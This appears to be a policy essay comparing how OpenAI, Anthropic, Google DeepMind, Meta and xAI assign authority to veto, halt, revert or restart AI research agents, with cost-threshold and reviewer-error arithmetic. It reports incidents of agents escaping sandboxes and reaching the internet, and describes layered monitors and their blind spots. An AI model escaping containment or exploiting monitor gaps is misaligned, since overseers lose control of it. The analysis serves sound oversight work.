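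The High security standard contains the framework's only rules about changes to code and infrastructure. OpenAI must authorise, document, test and approve every change, and must have "rollback procedures to revert to previous states". Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver. These rules come close to a veto over merges and a right to revert them, but they do not specify who the approvers are, who may order a rollback, or whether an AI reviewer can count as an approver. An appendix lists human approval of agents' actions as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI presents that list as illustrative.

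At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. For self-improvement, the Critical level means either an agent better than any human research scientist, or progress between generations of models at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is roughly a doubling, well below that pace, though it uses a different baseline. The framework does not name anyone to order the halt, but since leadership makes all final decisions, the chief executive presumably would.

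In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cyberattack abilities, but it had apparently not updated the framework. OpenAI had continued some training and testing of Astra in August, when it already thought the model might be Critical, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

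This may well have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI had by then described stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra, but it has not said publicly who decided that these measures met the Critical standard. This omission matters because whoever writes the standard can end the halt by finishing it.

### The Safety and Security Committee and internal research

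OpenAI's board already had the power to reverse decisions when the company restructured in October 2025. The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission alongside profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, several of which concern its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

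Under these agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require measures to reduce risk, up to stopping a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The agreements give the committee more power than the Preparedness Framework does, under which the SSC reviews decisions and only the full board may reverse them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

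The agreements are less clear on whether the SSC can halt internal research. They give it oversight of development, and "measures to reduce risk" could naturally include pausing a training run or cutting off an agent's internet access. But the strongest measure they spell out is stopping a release, and the case they expressly address is one in which the company's thresholds would permit a release. A company that wanted to resist could argue that the SSC can stop only releases.

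The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The power to stop a release would not have helped. The SSC would have had to use its general power to require safety measures, or to ask the Foundation's board to mandate a different course under the Preparedness Framework.

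Even on the broader reading, a committee of outside directors could not realistically halt an agent during an incident. It could forbid a class of experiments in advance, or keep work paused until the company met its conditions, but only if it knew about the work. The committee hears about a model when a release is planned, but an internal experiment may finish without its knowledge.

### OpenAI's rules of 2026

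OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. "In some cases" it also covers internal use, for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This is relevant to research agents. One of the framework's examples of a dangerous ability is inserting software flaws subtle enough to survive expert review.

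Under the framework, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not identify who approves it. For further detail on who decides about deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. The SAG and outside experts may contribute recommendations to the written justification, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

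Such a list of conditions could be very useful for deciding when to halt work. For example, if a justification assumes that agents cannot reach the internet and one of them does, a rule could require the work to stop until somebody writes a new justification. Under the framework, OpenAI instead reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model, and only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Under a separate plan for safety incidents, "response teams" contain an incident if necessary. These teams can presumably stop agents that are running, but the published framework does not state this or identify the teams' members.

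OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) contains the clearest published statement of who can halt running work. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

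Giving the duty to three teams makes it less likely that nobody responds, but the post does not specify whether one team can decide alone if they disagree. For example, the security team might want to pause a job when the research team is sure the alarm is false. The airline rule is clearer, since either the pilot or the dispatcher can keep a flight on the ground. OpenAI's wording suggests a similar rule, because a pause is the default whenever the teams cannot reach a conclusion. But a research team that considers the matter settled might not accept that the default applies.

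The same post is much less specific about restarts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI "worked through each workload individually to determine whether it could safely resume". Reviewing each job separately is sensible, since some were far riskier than others. But the post does not state who decided, or whether the people who wanted the results took part.

In September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They recommend a system that can alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines exclude internal deployment and that OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them. That framework could fill some of the gaps described here.

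#### The safety review between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, outsiders can use it as well. A model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage.

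Work must wait for this review, as it would at a hold point in a nuclear plant, but OpenAI does not name the reviewer or the person who must consent before the model can proceed. The review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" could mean that the SAG is entitled to examine any determination, or only that some of them reach it. Either way, OpenAI could move a model to the next stage without consulting the SAG and still follow its published rule.

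In the review before internal deployment, an OpenAI model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. 日本時事新聞 reports that once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

Many research agents may never reach this review, though, because the research stage includes using models as well as training them. Such use can be large. OpenAI mentions 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A run of that size can begin and end within the research stage, so the review between stages gives no one a chance to forbid it. OpenAI instead relies on isolation and monitoring to contain the agents. It also evaluates at each stage whether its protections are sufficient, but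 it does not appear to have described a separate approval for individual runs.

For smaller decisions, OpenAI gives some authority to the person using the agent. Employees who use Codex, its coding agent, must normally turn on Auto-Review, which identifies potentially dangerous actions and returns them to the employee. This is quick, and the employee usually understands the task best. But the employee also wants the task finished, so their review is a weak check on an action that would save them time at someone else's risk.

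Any employee may propose that OpenAI publish a safety incident, and the SAG also makes the final decision when people disagree about publication. Its authority over publication is clearer than its authority over whether the work that caused the incident may resume.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The third revision after that, version 3.3, took effect on 26 May. Under the new policy, the company publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, and roadmaps with goals for its safety work.

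Before the rewrite, the policy was unusually specific about who decided. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together determined whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The RSO's duties included approving relevant decisions about training as well as deployment, interpreting the policy, and telling the board about serious violations.

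Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) more authority than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The RSO had to take part in deployment decisions, whereas the SAG advises a chief executive who can proceed without it. An RSO who refused could presumably have prevented a deployment, at least until the chief executive replaced the RSO or persuaded the board to change the policy. Version 3.0 has since replaced version 2.2, which is now only evidence of how Anthropic has divided authority in the past.

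The LTBT gained powers in April 2026 with version 3.2. It may now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of external reviewers and brief it regularly. The power to approve reviewers is a real decision right, since a company that chose its own reviewers could pick friendly ones. None of these powers lets the trust stop work. If a review found that research agents were dangerous and management ignored the finding, the trust would have to rely on the directors it elects. They could direct management to act or replace the chief executive, but either step would take far longer than most agents' tasks.

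Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development in certain circumstances, but version 3.1 clarified that the company remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems" whenever it considers this appropriate. Any company is free to stop its own work, so the clarification only confirms that the policy does not prevent a pause. Anthropic's summary of the change does not specify who may order a pause on the company's behalf, which would be more useful to an employee worried about a particular experiment.

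Whoever judges whether a threshold has been reached has considerable influence over research agents. Version 3.1 clarifies that the threshold for automated research concerns a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve, compared with 2018 to 2024, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. METR later estimated close to a doubling for Anthropic, but with a wide range and from a more recent baseline, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

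Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty in February 2026, under the old policy. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. This was sensible, because a duty that applies whether or not the threshold has been crossed depends less on one person's judgement. However, a duty to write a report does not give anyone a new power to halt work.

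Anthropic's published plans from October 2024 apply more directly to the daily work of agents. They include mandatory review of production code, security team review of every infrastructure change, and approval by several people for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the security team can refuse a change, it has a veto over some of what agents produce. But Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and "reviewed" does not necessarily mean approved. The plans also date from before Claude came to write most of the company's code.

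### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to review and approve the response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. It gave three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model had reached such a level, the appropriate body also had to find the company's safety case adequate before the company made the model generally available.

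This is stronger than an advisory role, because the release had to wait for the committee's approval. But the councils were only examples, so outsiders could not tell which one would decide a particular case or what would happen if two disagreed. Google DeepMind has described the Responsibility and Safety Council as evaluating research projects and advising the teams behind them, and the AGI Safety Council as addressing extreme risks from very capable systems. A dangerous research agent could plausibly concern both councils.

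In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research. This rule applies more directly to research agents than the others described here. It takes effect before the agents start work on a large scale, when a veto is least disruptive. The framework did not assign the power to stop such agents once they were running, undo their work or let them resume.

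Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set two risk levels at which the company would restrict a model. If a model reached the high level, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team until the company had reduced the risk. At the critical level, Meta would stop developing the model and restrict access to a small number of experts. Senior decision-makers would review the assessments, but the framework did not give their positions, so it does not show whether they included a safety official or were also responsible for the product.

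xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 was unusual in expressly providing for the shutdown of a running system. If letting a system continue would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would temporarily shut it down completely until it had worked out a more targeted response. This could apply to a research agent as well as to a public chatbot. The framework also stated that xAI intended to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. But it assigned the shutdown decision to the company as a whole, so an engineer on duty could not have known from the framework whether she was allowed to make it.

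### The documents compared

In this table, "named" means the documents described above give the decision to a particular office, team or body. "Not stated" means they assign it only to the company as a whole or to no one. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions of their documents.

| Company | Veto a release | Veto internal deployment | Halt a running agent job | Revert | Restart |
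|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named: chief executive or designee; SSC may stop a release. Advisory: SAG | Named for significant new agents: chief executive or designee. Advisory: SAG. Otherwise not stated | Named for the most serious alerts: safety, security and research teams | Not stated, though procedures must exist | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Named in version 2.2: chief executive and RSO | Partly named in version 2.2: RSO approved relevant training and deployment decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
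| Google DeepMind | Named: a governance body, such as one of three councils | Partly named: safety case review for large-scale use of some models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Partly named: senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though the company may shut a system down | Not stated | Not stated |

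The table mostly supports the view that companies' rules are most specific about releases and least specific about work in progress. Four of the five companies say who can block a release, although Meta gives only that person's seniority. One says who should halt a running job, and none says who may revert an agent's work or restart it after a halt.

OpenAI's rules on halts are a partial exception, because the company is quite exact about how quickly a halt must happen. Its rule for serious alerts sets a time limit, which its rules on releases lack, and since November it has also described a central control that cuts off research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is much less exact about who has the final say when people disagree over whether to halt.

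Some of the difference between release and research decisions is justified. A release is a single event that the company can plan for, and it exposes the public to the model. Research involves a huge number of small decisions, and expecting a chief executive to approve each rollback would be unreasonable. But a policy could assign such decisions by type without naming an individual for each. The offshore oil rules, for example, require every operator to define who has ultimate work authority at any moment.

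Someone at a company may also have the power to halt, revert or veto agents' work even if its published policy doesn't mention it. OpenAI has an unpublished incident plan, and every company has managers who can tell their staff to stop. Where no special rule applies, a research lead probably decides, as an ordinary manager, whether her own team's agents may continue. That may work well for a wasteful experiment, but it is less reassuring if the agents are dangerous and the lead badly wants the result.

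Some of these documents are also easier to change than others. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go to the SAG for a recommendation before leadership decides. OpenAI must show material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, so readers can see which powers have changed. OpenAI's rule on who should pause a running job appears in a blog post that describes its "current implementation", and the company has not committed to consulting or telling anyone before it changes that rule.

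## Dividing authority between safety teams, research leads, executives and boards

To fill the gaps in these documents, a company has to decide how likely harm must be before someone halts an agent, how many people must agree, and who those people should be. Arithmetic helps with the first two decisions, but the third depends more on what each person knows and stands to lose.

### How likely harm must be before a halt

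Suppose a monitor raises an alert about a large experiment, and the engineer on duty puts the probability of serious harm at *p*. If she halts the experiment and it was safe, the company loses *C*, the cost of a false halt. If she lets it run and it was dangerous, the company loses *L*, the loss from a missed halt. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. She should halt when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

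*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a day's halt costs $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and the harm would cost $20 million. The threshold for halting is then a probability of harm of 200,000 / 20,200,000, or about 1%. The engineer should halt the experiment even if she is 98% sure that it is harmless, because the remaining 2% chance of harm is above the threshold.

Machine learning researchers use the same rule when a program must sort cases into two classes and one kind of error is worse than the other. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it from choosing the option with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is also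 about 1% when a false halt costs $200 and a missed halt costs $20,000.

*L* should be the extra loss from failing to halt, which is the cost of the harm minus the cost of the halt. Even a justified halt costs money, since the computers stand idle whether or not the danger was real. Subtracting this cost makes almost no difference in the example. But suppose a halt costs $5 million and the harm would cost $10 million. The extra loss is then $5 million, so the threshold is 50%. Someone who used the full $10 million would get 33% and halt too readily. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, in which people measure different costs from different baselines.

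The threshold also depends on how long the halt lasts. If the cost builds up evenly over the day, an hour's pause costs about $8,300 and the threshold falls to 0.04%. Pausing for an hour is reasonable even on very weak evidence, as long as that is enough time to find out whether the alarm is real. Halting the experiment for a week requires much stronger evidence.

The weakest part of the calculation is *p*, because nobody can estimate it well for a new kind of agent. Ling and Sheng describe a method that only requires ranking cases correctly from least to most suspicious. It tries different cut-offs on past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. An AI company could do this with records of incidents and ordinary work. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by replaying the activity recorded in the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety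 checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. But one incident is too few to set a cut-off, and the replay gives no information about false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it terminates research jobs or how many false alerts have led it to intervene.

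People who agree about *p* may still disagree about halting. A research lead may feel the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. She will then act as if *L* were $2 million, which gives a threshold of about 9%. A safety officer who feels all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost of delay will act as if *C* were $20,000, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. If both put the probability of harm at 3%, the lead will want to continue and the officer will want to halt. More evidence about the agent may never settle their dispute. A company can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on rough values of *C* and *L* for each kind of task before anyone knows whose project will be halted.

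### How many people must agree

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as anyone approves it. A committee requires approval from a fixed number of its members.

A company that lets any one reviewer halt an agent makes decisions like a hierarchy, because the work continues only if every reviewer accepts it. If halting requires a unanimous decision, the company is more like a polyarchy, since a single reviewer who wants the work to continue can keep the agent running.

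Suppose three reviewers assess each experiment independently. Each misses 30% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of safe experiments. These rates and the costs in the table are illustrative. The table uses the earlier values of *C* and *L*.

| Rule for halting | Dangers missed | Safe work halted | Average cost per experiment if 1 in 100 is dangerous | Average cost if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
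| Any one may halt | 2.7% | 14.3% | $33,600 | $29,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 0.7% | $44,600 | $5,800 |
| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0.01% | $131,400 | $13,200 |

A single reviewer would miss 30% of dangers. If any one of the three may halt the work, the formulas given for pilots and dispatchers apply, and the group misses 0.3³ = 2.7%. If two must agree, the group also misses dangers that only one reviewer notices, so the rate is 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6%. If all three must agree, the group misses any danger that at least one reviewer misses, which is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. Requiring two to agree therefore catches somewhat more dangers than relying on one reviewer, while requiring all three catches far fewer.

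The best rule for halting experiments depends on how many are dangerous. Letting any one reviewer halt an experiment is best if more than about 0.7% are dangerous. Below that, requiring two reviewers to agree is better, because almost all of the loss comes from stopping safe work. Requiring all three is best only if fewer than about one experiment in 6,000 is dangerous. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's general result that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it receives are worse. A single reviewer should therefore be able to halt a job that a monitor has flagged, since flagged jobs are much more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones.

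Permission to start work raises the same problem in reverse. If a researcher needs approval from only one of three managers, she can take a refused proposal to the next. A dangerous proposal goes ahead unless all three recognise the danger, so 65.7% of such proposals are approved. The company can prevent this by recording refusals and letting only a named person overturn them.

Asking reviewers one after another takes less of their time, because a refusal ends the process. If all three must approve and the error rates are the same, a safe proposal would need 2.85 reviews on average and a dangerous one 1.39. But the proposal may have to wait in three queues, which is often acceptable for a veto because the work has not begun. When an agent is already running, all the reviewers should check it at the same time, and whoever sees the danger first should be able to act.

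#### The case against letting anyone halt

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several people can each take an action alone. All of them want the common good, but each judges the action's value with some random error, and the action happens if even one person overestimates its value by enough. In one example, the action is harmful and each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%. The same mathematics applies when any one person can block a beneficial action.

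Even employees who are neither timid nor malicious can stop valuable research by mistake. Suppose 1,000 employees can each halt the training of the next model, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of becoming wrongly convinced that it is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false halt in any given month is 63%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence, take a majority vote, or leave the decision to one person or an existing institution. Each person can also demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and that evidence should be stronger when more people have the power to act.

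It is debatable how far the unilateralist's curse should limit the right to halt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique, emphasises the original paper's concession that history does not clearly support more conformity. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, asking them to conform makes matters worse. Such pressures are likely in a company, where stopping a colleague's work is awkward. The curse is also milder when others can undo the action, as they can with most halts. It is therefore a weak argument against letting anyone impose a short halt, but a much stronger one against letting one person keep a major project stopped for weeks.

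### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three read the same log, and that in a fifth of dangerous experiments the agent leaves nothing suspicious in it. All three will miss those experiments. If each reviewer still misses 30% of dangerous experiments overall, she must miss one in eight of the rest, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. When any one reviewer may halt an experiment, the group now misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%, of dangerous experiments instead of 2.7%.

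Two reviewers with independent information would miss only 9%. A company would therefore do better to give its second reviewer a different source of evidence, such as network traffic, than to add a third reviewer of the same log. Automated monitors built from the same model have a similar weakness, since they may all miss the same trick.

Shared incentives also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. If all three reviewers will get a bonus when the next model ships on time, each has a reason to interpret a doubtful case as harmless. A majority vote will not correct this, because voting reduces bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. Three reviewers from the same project may therefore offer little more protection than one.

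Reviewers may also look less carefully when they know that others will look too. Sah and Stiglitz mostly treat each person's error rate as fixed, but acknowledge that it can depend on how the organisation makes decisions. They also observe that as more people must approve an important decision, each person's role in it becomes less important. If sharing the job raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 67%, three reviewers together catch no more dangers than one did alone, even if any of them may halt the work. Naming one person who must investigate each alert, while leaving others free to halt the work, avoids some of this loss of care.

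### Safety teams

A safety team can halt research without delaying its own work. Its members also see alerts from many projects, so they may recognise a pattern that looks like a harmless oddity to someone who has seen it only once.

The usual objection to letting safety teams halt research agents is that they will do it too often. Colleagues will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but few will thank them for research that finished on time. Safety teams may therefore act as if halting work did almost no harm.

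Many false halts do not prove this, however. If the right threshold is 1%, 99 out of 100 halts made exactly at the threshold will be unnecessary. In the example, those 99 would cost $19.8 million, and the remaining one would prevent a loss of $20 million. A team that found a real danger in one halt out of 50 would be wrong 98% of the time and still save the company money. The company should judge the team by the total cost of its unnecessary halts and the dangers it misses. It can also limit the damage from excessive caution by letting the team halt work at once but requiring someone else's agreement to keep it stopped for long.

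Another objection is that researchers will stop worrying about safety once it becomes another team's job. They may come to treat the absence of a refusal as proof that an experiment is safe. The best answer is to let both the safety team and the researcher halt an experiment, and to keep the researcher responsible for warning signs she could have seen herself. Researchers will probably still become somewhat less careful, but a company without a safety team would lose the extra check.

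A safety team's independence also depends on who can reorganise it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024 and moved him to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the position the following spring, saying that he wanted to return to building things. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several other teams and put safety governance under the SAG. There is no sign that either man lost his position for trying to stop something. But an official who can halt a project the chief executive favours needs more job security than they had. A company could give its head of safety a fixed term and require the board's consent to end it early.

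### Research leads

A research lead usually understands the experiment better than any reviewer. She knows whether a strange result is a familiar bug and when an agent can stop without corrupting data. Someone who halts or reverts her team's work without consulting her may cause damage that a short conversation would have prevented.

She also wants the result. Her reputation may depend on it, and she may have spent months persuading the company to provide the computers. Even if she is honest, she has had a long time to think of arguments that the experiment is safe, and less reason to look for ways it could go wrong.

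A research lead has an interest in continuing her own experiments, which is a strong argument against giving her the final decision to continue them. When she stops one, she acts against that interest, so others should take her concern very seriously. Her opinion is weaker evidence when she wants to continue. It therefore makes sense to let her halt her team's agents without anyone else's approval, and to keep a halt by someone else in force whether or not she agrees.

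The company can use her knowledge by requiring whoever halts the work to hear her explanation promptly. She might show, for instance, that an apparent attack was a test the security team had approved. But if the company required her consent, two people would have to agree to every halt, and the company would miss more dangers.

### Executives

The chief executive has to answer to investors and customers if a halt delays the next model by a month, and also if an agent attacks another company. Few others in the company face both consequences so directly, which is a good reason to trust her with large decisions. She can also stop work across several departments and move staff to fix the problem.

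The delay caused by a halt is more vivid, however, than the harm a halt might prevent, because the delay is certain and starts at once, while the harm is uncertain and may fall mostly on outsiders. Competition makes this imbalance worse. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it chose to pause without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. An executive in this position may suspect that stopping will only let a less careful rival get ahead.

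Executives sometimes halt or delay work despite commercial pressure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's stoppage lasted 11 days after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incident. These cases do not show how often executives make such decisions, because a company has little reason to publicise a halt that it considered and rejected.

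The best reply to the objection is to require a second person's approval for the decisions in which executives are most exposed to commercial pressure. If the chief executive and an independent head of safety must both approve a dangerous step, either can prevent it, and the chief executive remains accountable for the project. She should still be able to halt work by herself, since commercial pressure rarely leads executives to halt too much.

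### Boards

Outside directors do not run projects, and because they can replace the chief executive, the board is the only body in the company that can reliably overrule her. But it is too slow to halt a running agent. During the September breach, Business Today reports, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, before most boards could have arranged to meet.

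Speed matters much less for a veto on the next model, a rule about what agents may access, or the restart of a project that has been stopped for days. Boards can also settle some urgent cases in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a board set limits on the authority of automated research systems, and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. If an agent crosses one of the board's limits, the engineer on duty can enforce it without waiting for the board.

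A more serious problem is that directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise. An executive who wants to continue can give them a long, accurate report that omits the most worrying result, and they may lack the expertise to notice. Outsiders can seldom tell how well a board handles this problem. In an Associated Press interview published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the chair of OpenAI's SSC said his committee could request that releases be delayed until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

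Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with binding power to approve new training and wider permissions for AI systems, and a separate team to estimate risks, independent of the people who manage them. She designed this for a hypothetical US government project, in which Congress would give the board its legal authority. A company would have to write the board's powers into its own rules, but it could copy the separate team quite easily. The board's only risk estimate would then not come from the people who want to continue.

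Outside assessors can also help. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The public version matters less to a board than whether assessors can report to directors privately and in full, which a company should guarantee if it wants its board to have real power.

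### Three tasks allocated

The following allocation applies these arguments to an invented company, again with illustrative costs. *C* for the next model assumes a delay of several weeks.

| | Routine code change | Experiment with network access | Change to the training of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* and *L* | $1,000 and $50,000 | $200,000 and $20 million | $20 million and $5 billion |
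| Halting threshold | About 2% | About 1% | About 0.4% |
| Veto before work begins or is merged | Automated reviewer, or the person responsible for that code | Research lead or security team; both must approve | Research lead, head of safety or chief executive; all must approve. Board committee may also refuse |
| Halt | Automated monitor or any researcher | Automated monitor or any employee | Automated monitor, or anyone on the training or safety team, for up to a day; then head of safety or chief executive |
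| Revert | Person responsible for that code | Research lead; security team for changes to permissions or security | Head of safety or chief executive, after hearing the research lead |
| Restart | Person responsible for that code | Named member of the security team who did not set up the experiment | Head of safety and chief executive together, with notice to the board committee |
| Override | Research lead, unless the halt concerns security | Head of safety | Board committee |

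The thresholds are fairly similar, but the sums at risk are very different. A wrong decision about a routine change wastes at most $50,000, which would not pay for much discussion by senior staff. A wrong decision about the next model could cost billions, so it is worth consulting several people with different information. The ratio of *C* to *L* determines how sure someone must be before halting, and the size of both determines how much effort the company should put into the decision.

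One person can hold most of the rights over a routine change because the harm is limited and the company can usually repair it. Rights over network access should be split among more people, since an agent can damage other people's systems and nobody can revert that. OpenAI is stricter in one respect, as it now considers it responsible to train its frontier models with no live internet access. As in the offshore oil rule, anyone may stop the work, but only a designated person may let it resume. Here that person must also be independent of the experiment.

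*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In the allocation above, the research lead could write such a document for the next model, but the head of safety and the chief executive would both have to accept it. The one-day limit on a halt by ordinary staff keeps one mistaken person from stopping the project for weeks. If the limit expires before either senior official has decided, the work should stay stopped. Otherwise, they could end a halt by ignoring it.

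Some tasks will move from one column to another. The agent's change to save memory in the training code is routine at first, but once the next model's training run uses that code, an error in it could damage the model. The person who wants the change merged has a reason to call it routine. The company should therefore let the safety team move any task to a stricter column, and should make the move automatic when a change alters code that the next model will use.

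## Halting agents while they are working

A right to halt an agent is of little use if the halt comes after the damage. The agent keeps working until a monitor or a person notices the problem, someone decides that it justifies a halt, and the company's systems cut the agent off. OpenAI has published time limits for these steps, and two incidents in 2026 give some idea of which steps take longest.

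### From a concern to an alert

At OpenAI, halting an agent usually begins with an automated monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes four layers of review. First, lightweight detectors look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to flag liberally, accepting false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If there is still concern, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network records before determining whether to alert a person.

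At each layer, a monitor that drops a concern in effect lets the agent continue, and usually no person learns of it. OpenAI partly guards against this by sending the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the first did not flag. The monitors also rely partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect its real aims. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to reduce it.

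Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that employees and users can flag incidents for OpenAI's response teams. An employee who can only flag an incident must wait for someone else to act.

Some problems show up only as a trend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks flags during a training run and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify it. A steady rise in flags would justify a halt even if a single flag may mean little. A deadline of minutes for halting an agent would not help anyone judge such a trend, but it matters a great deal when an agent is already breaking out of its environment.

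### The 30-minute rule

In its August 2026 post on pacing, OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, and the safety, security and research teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

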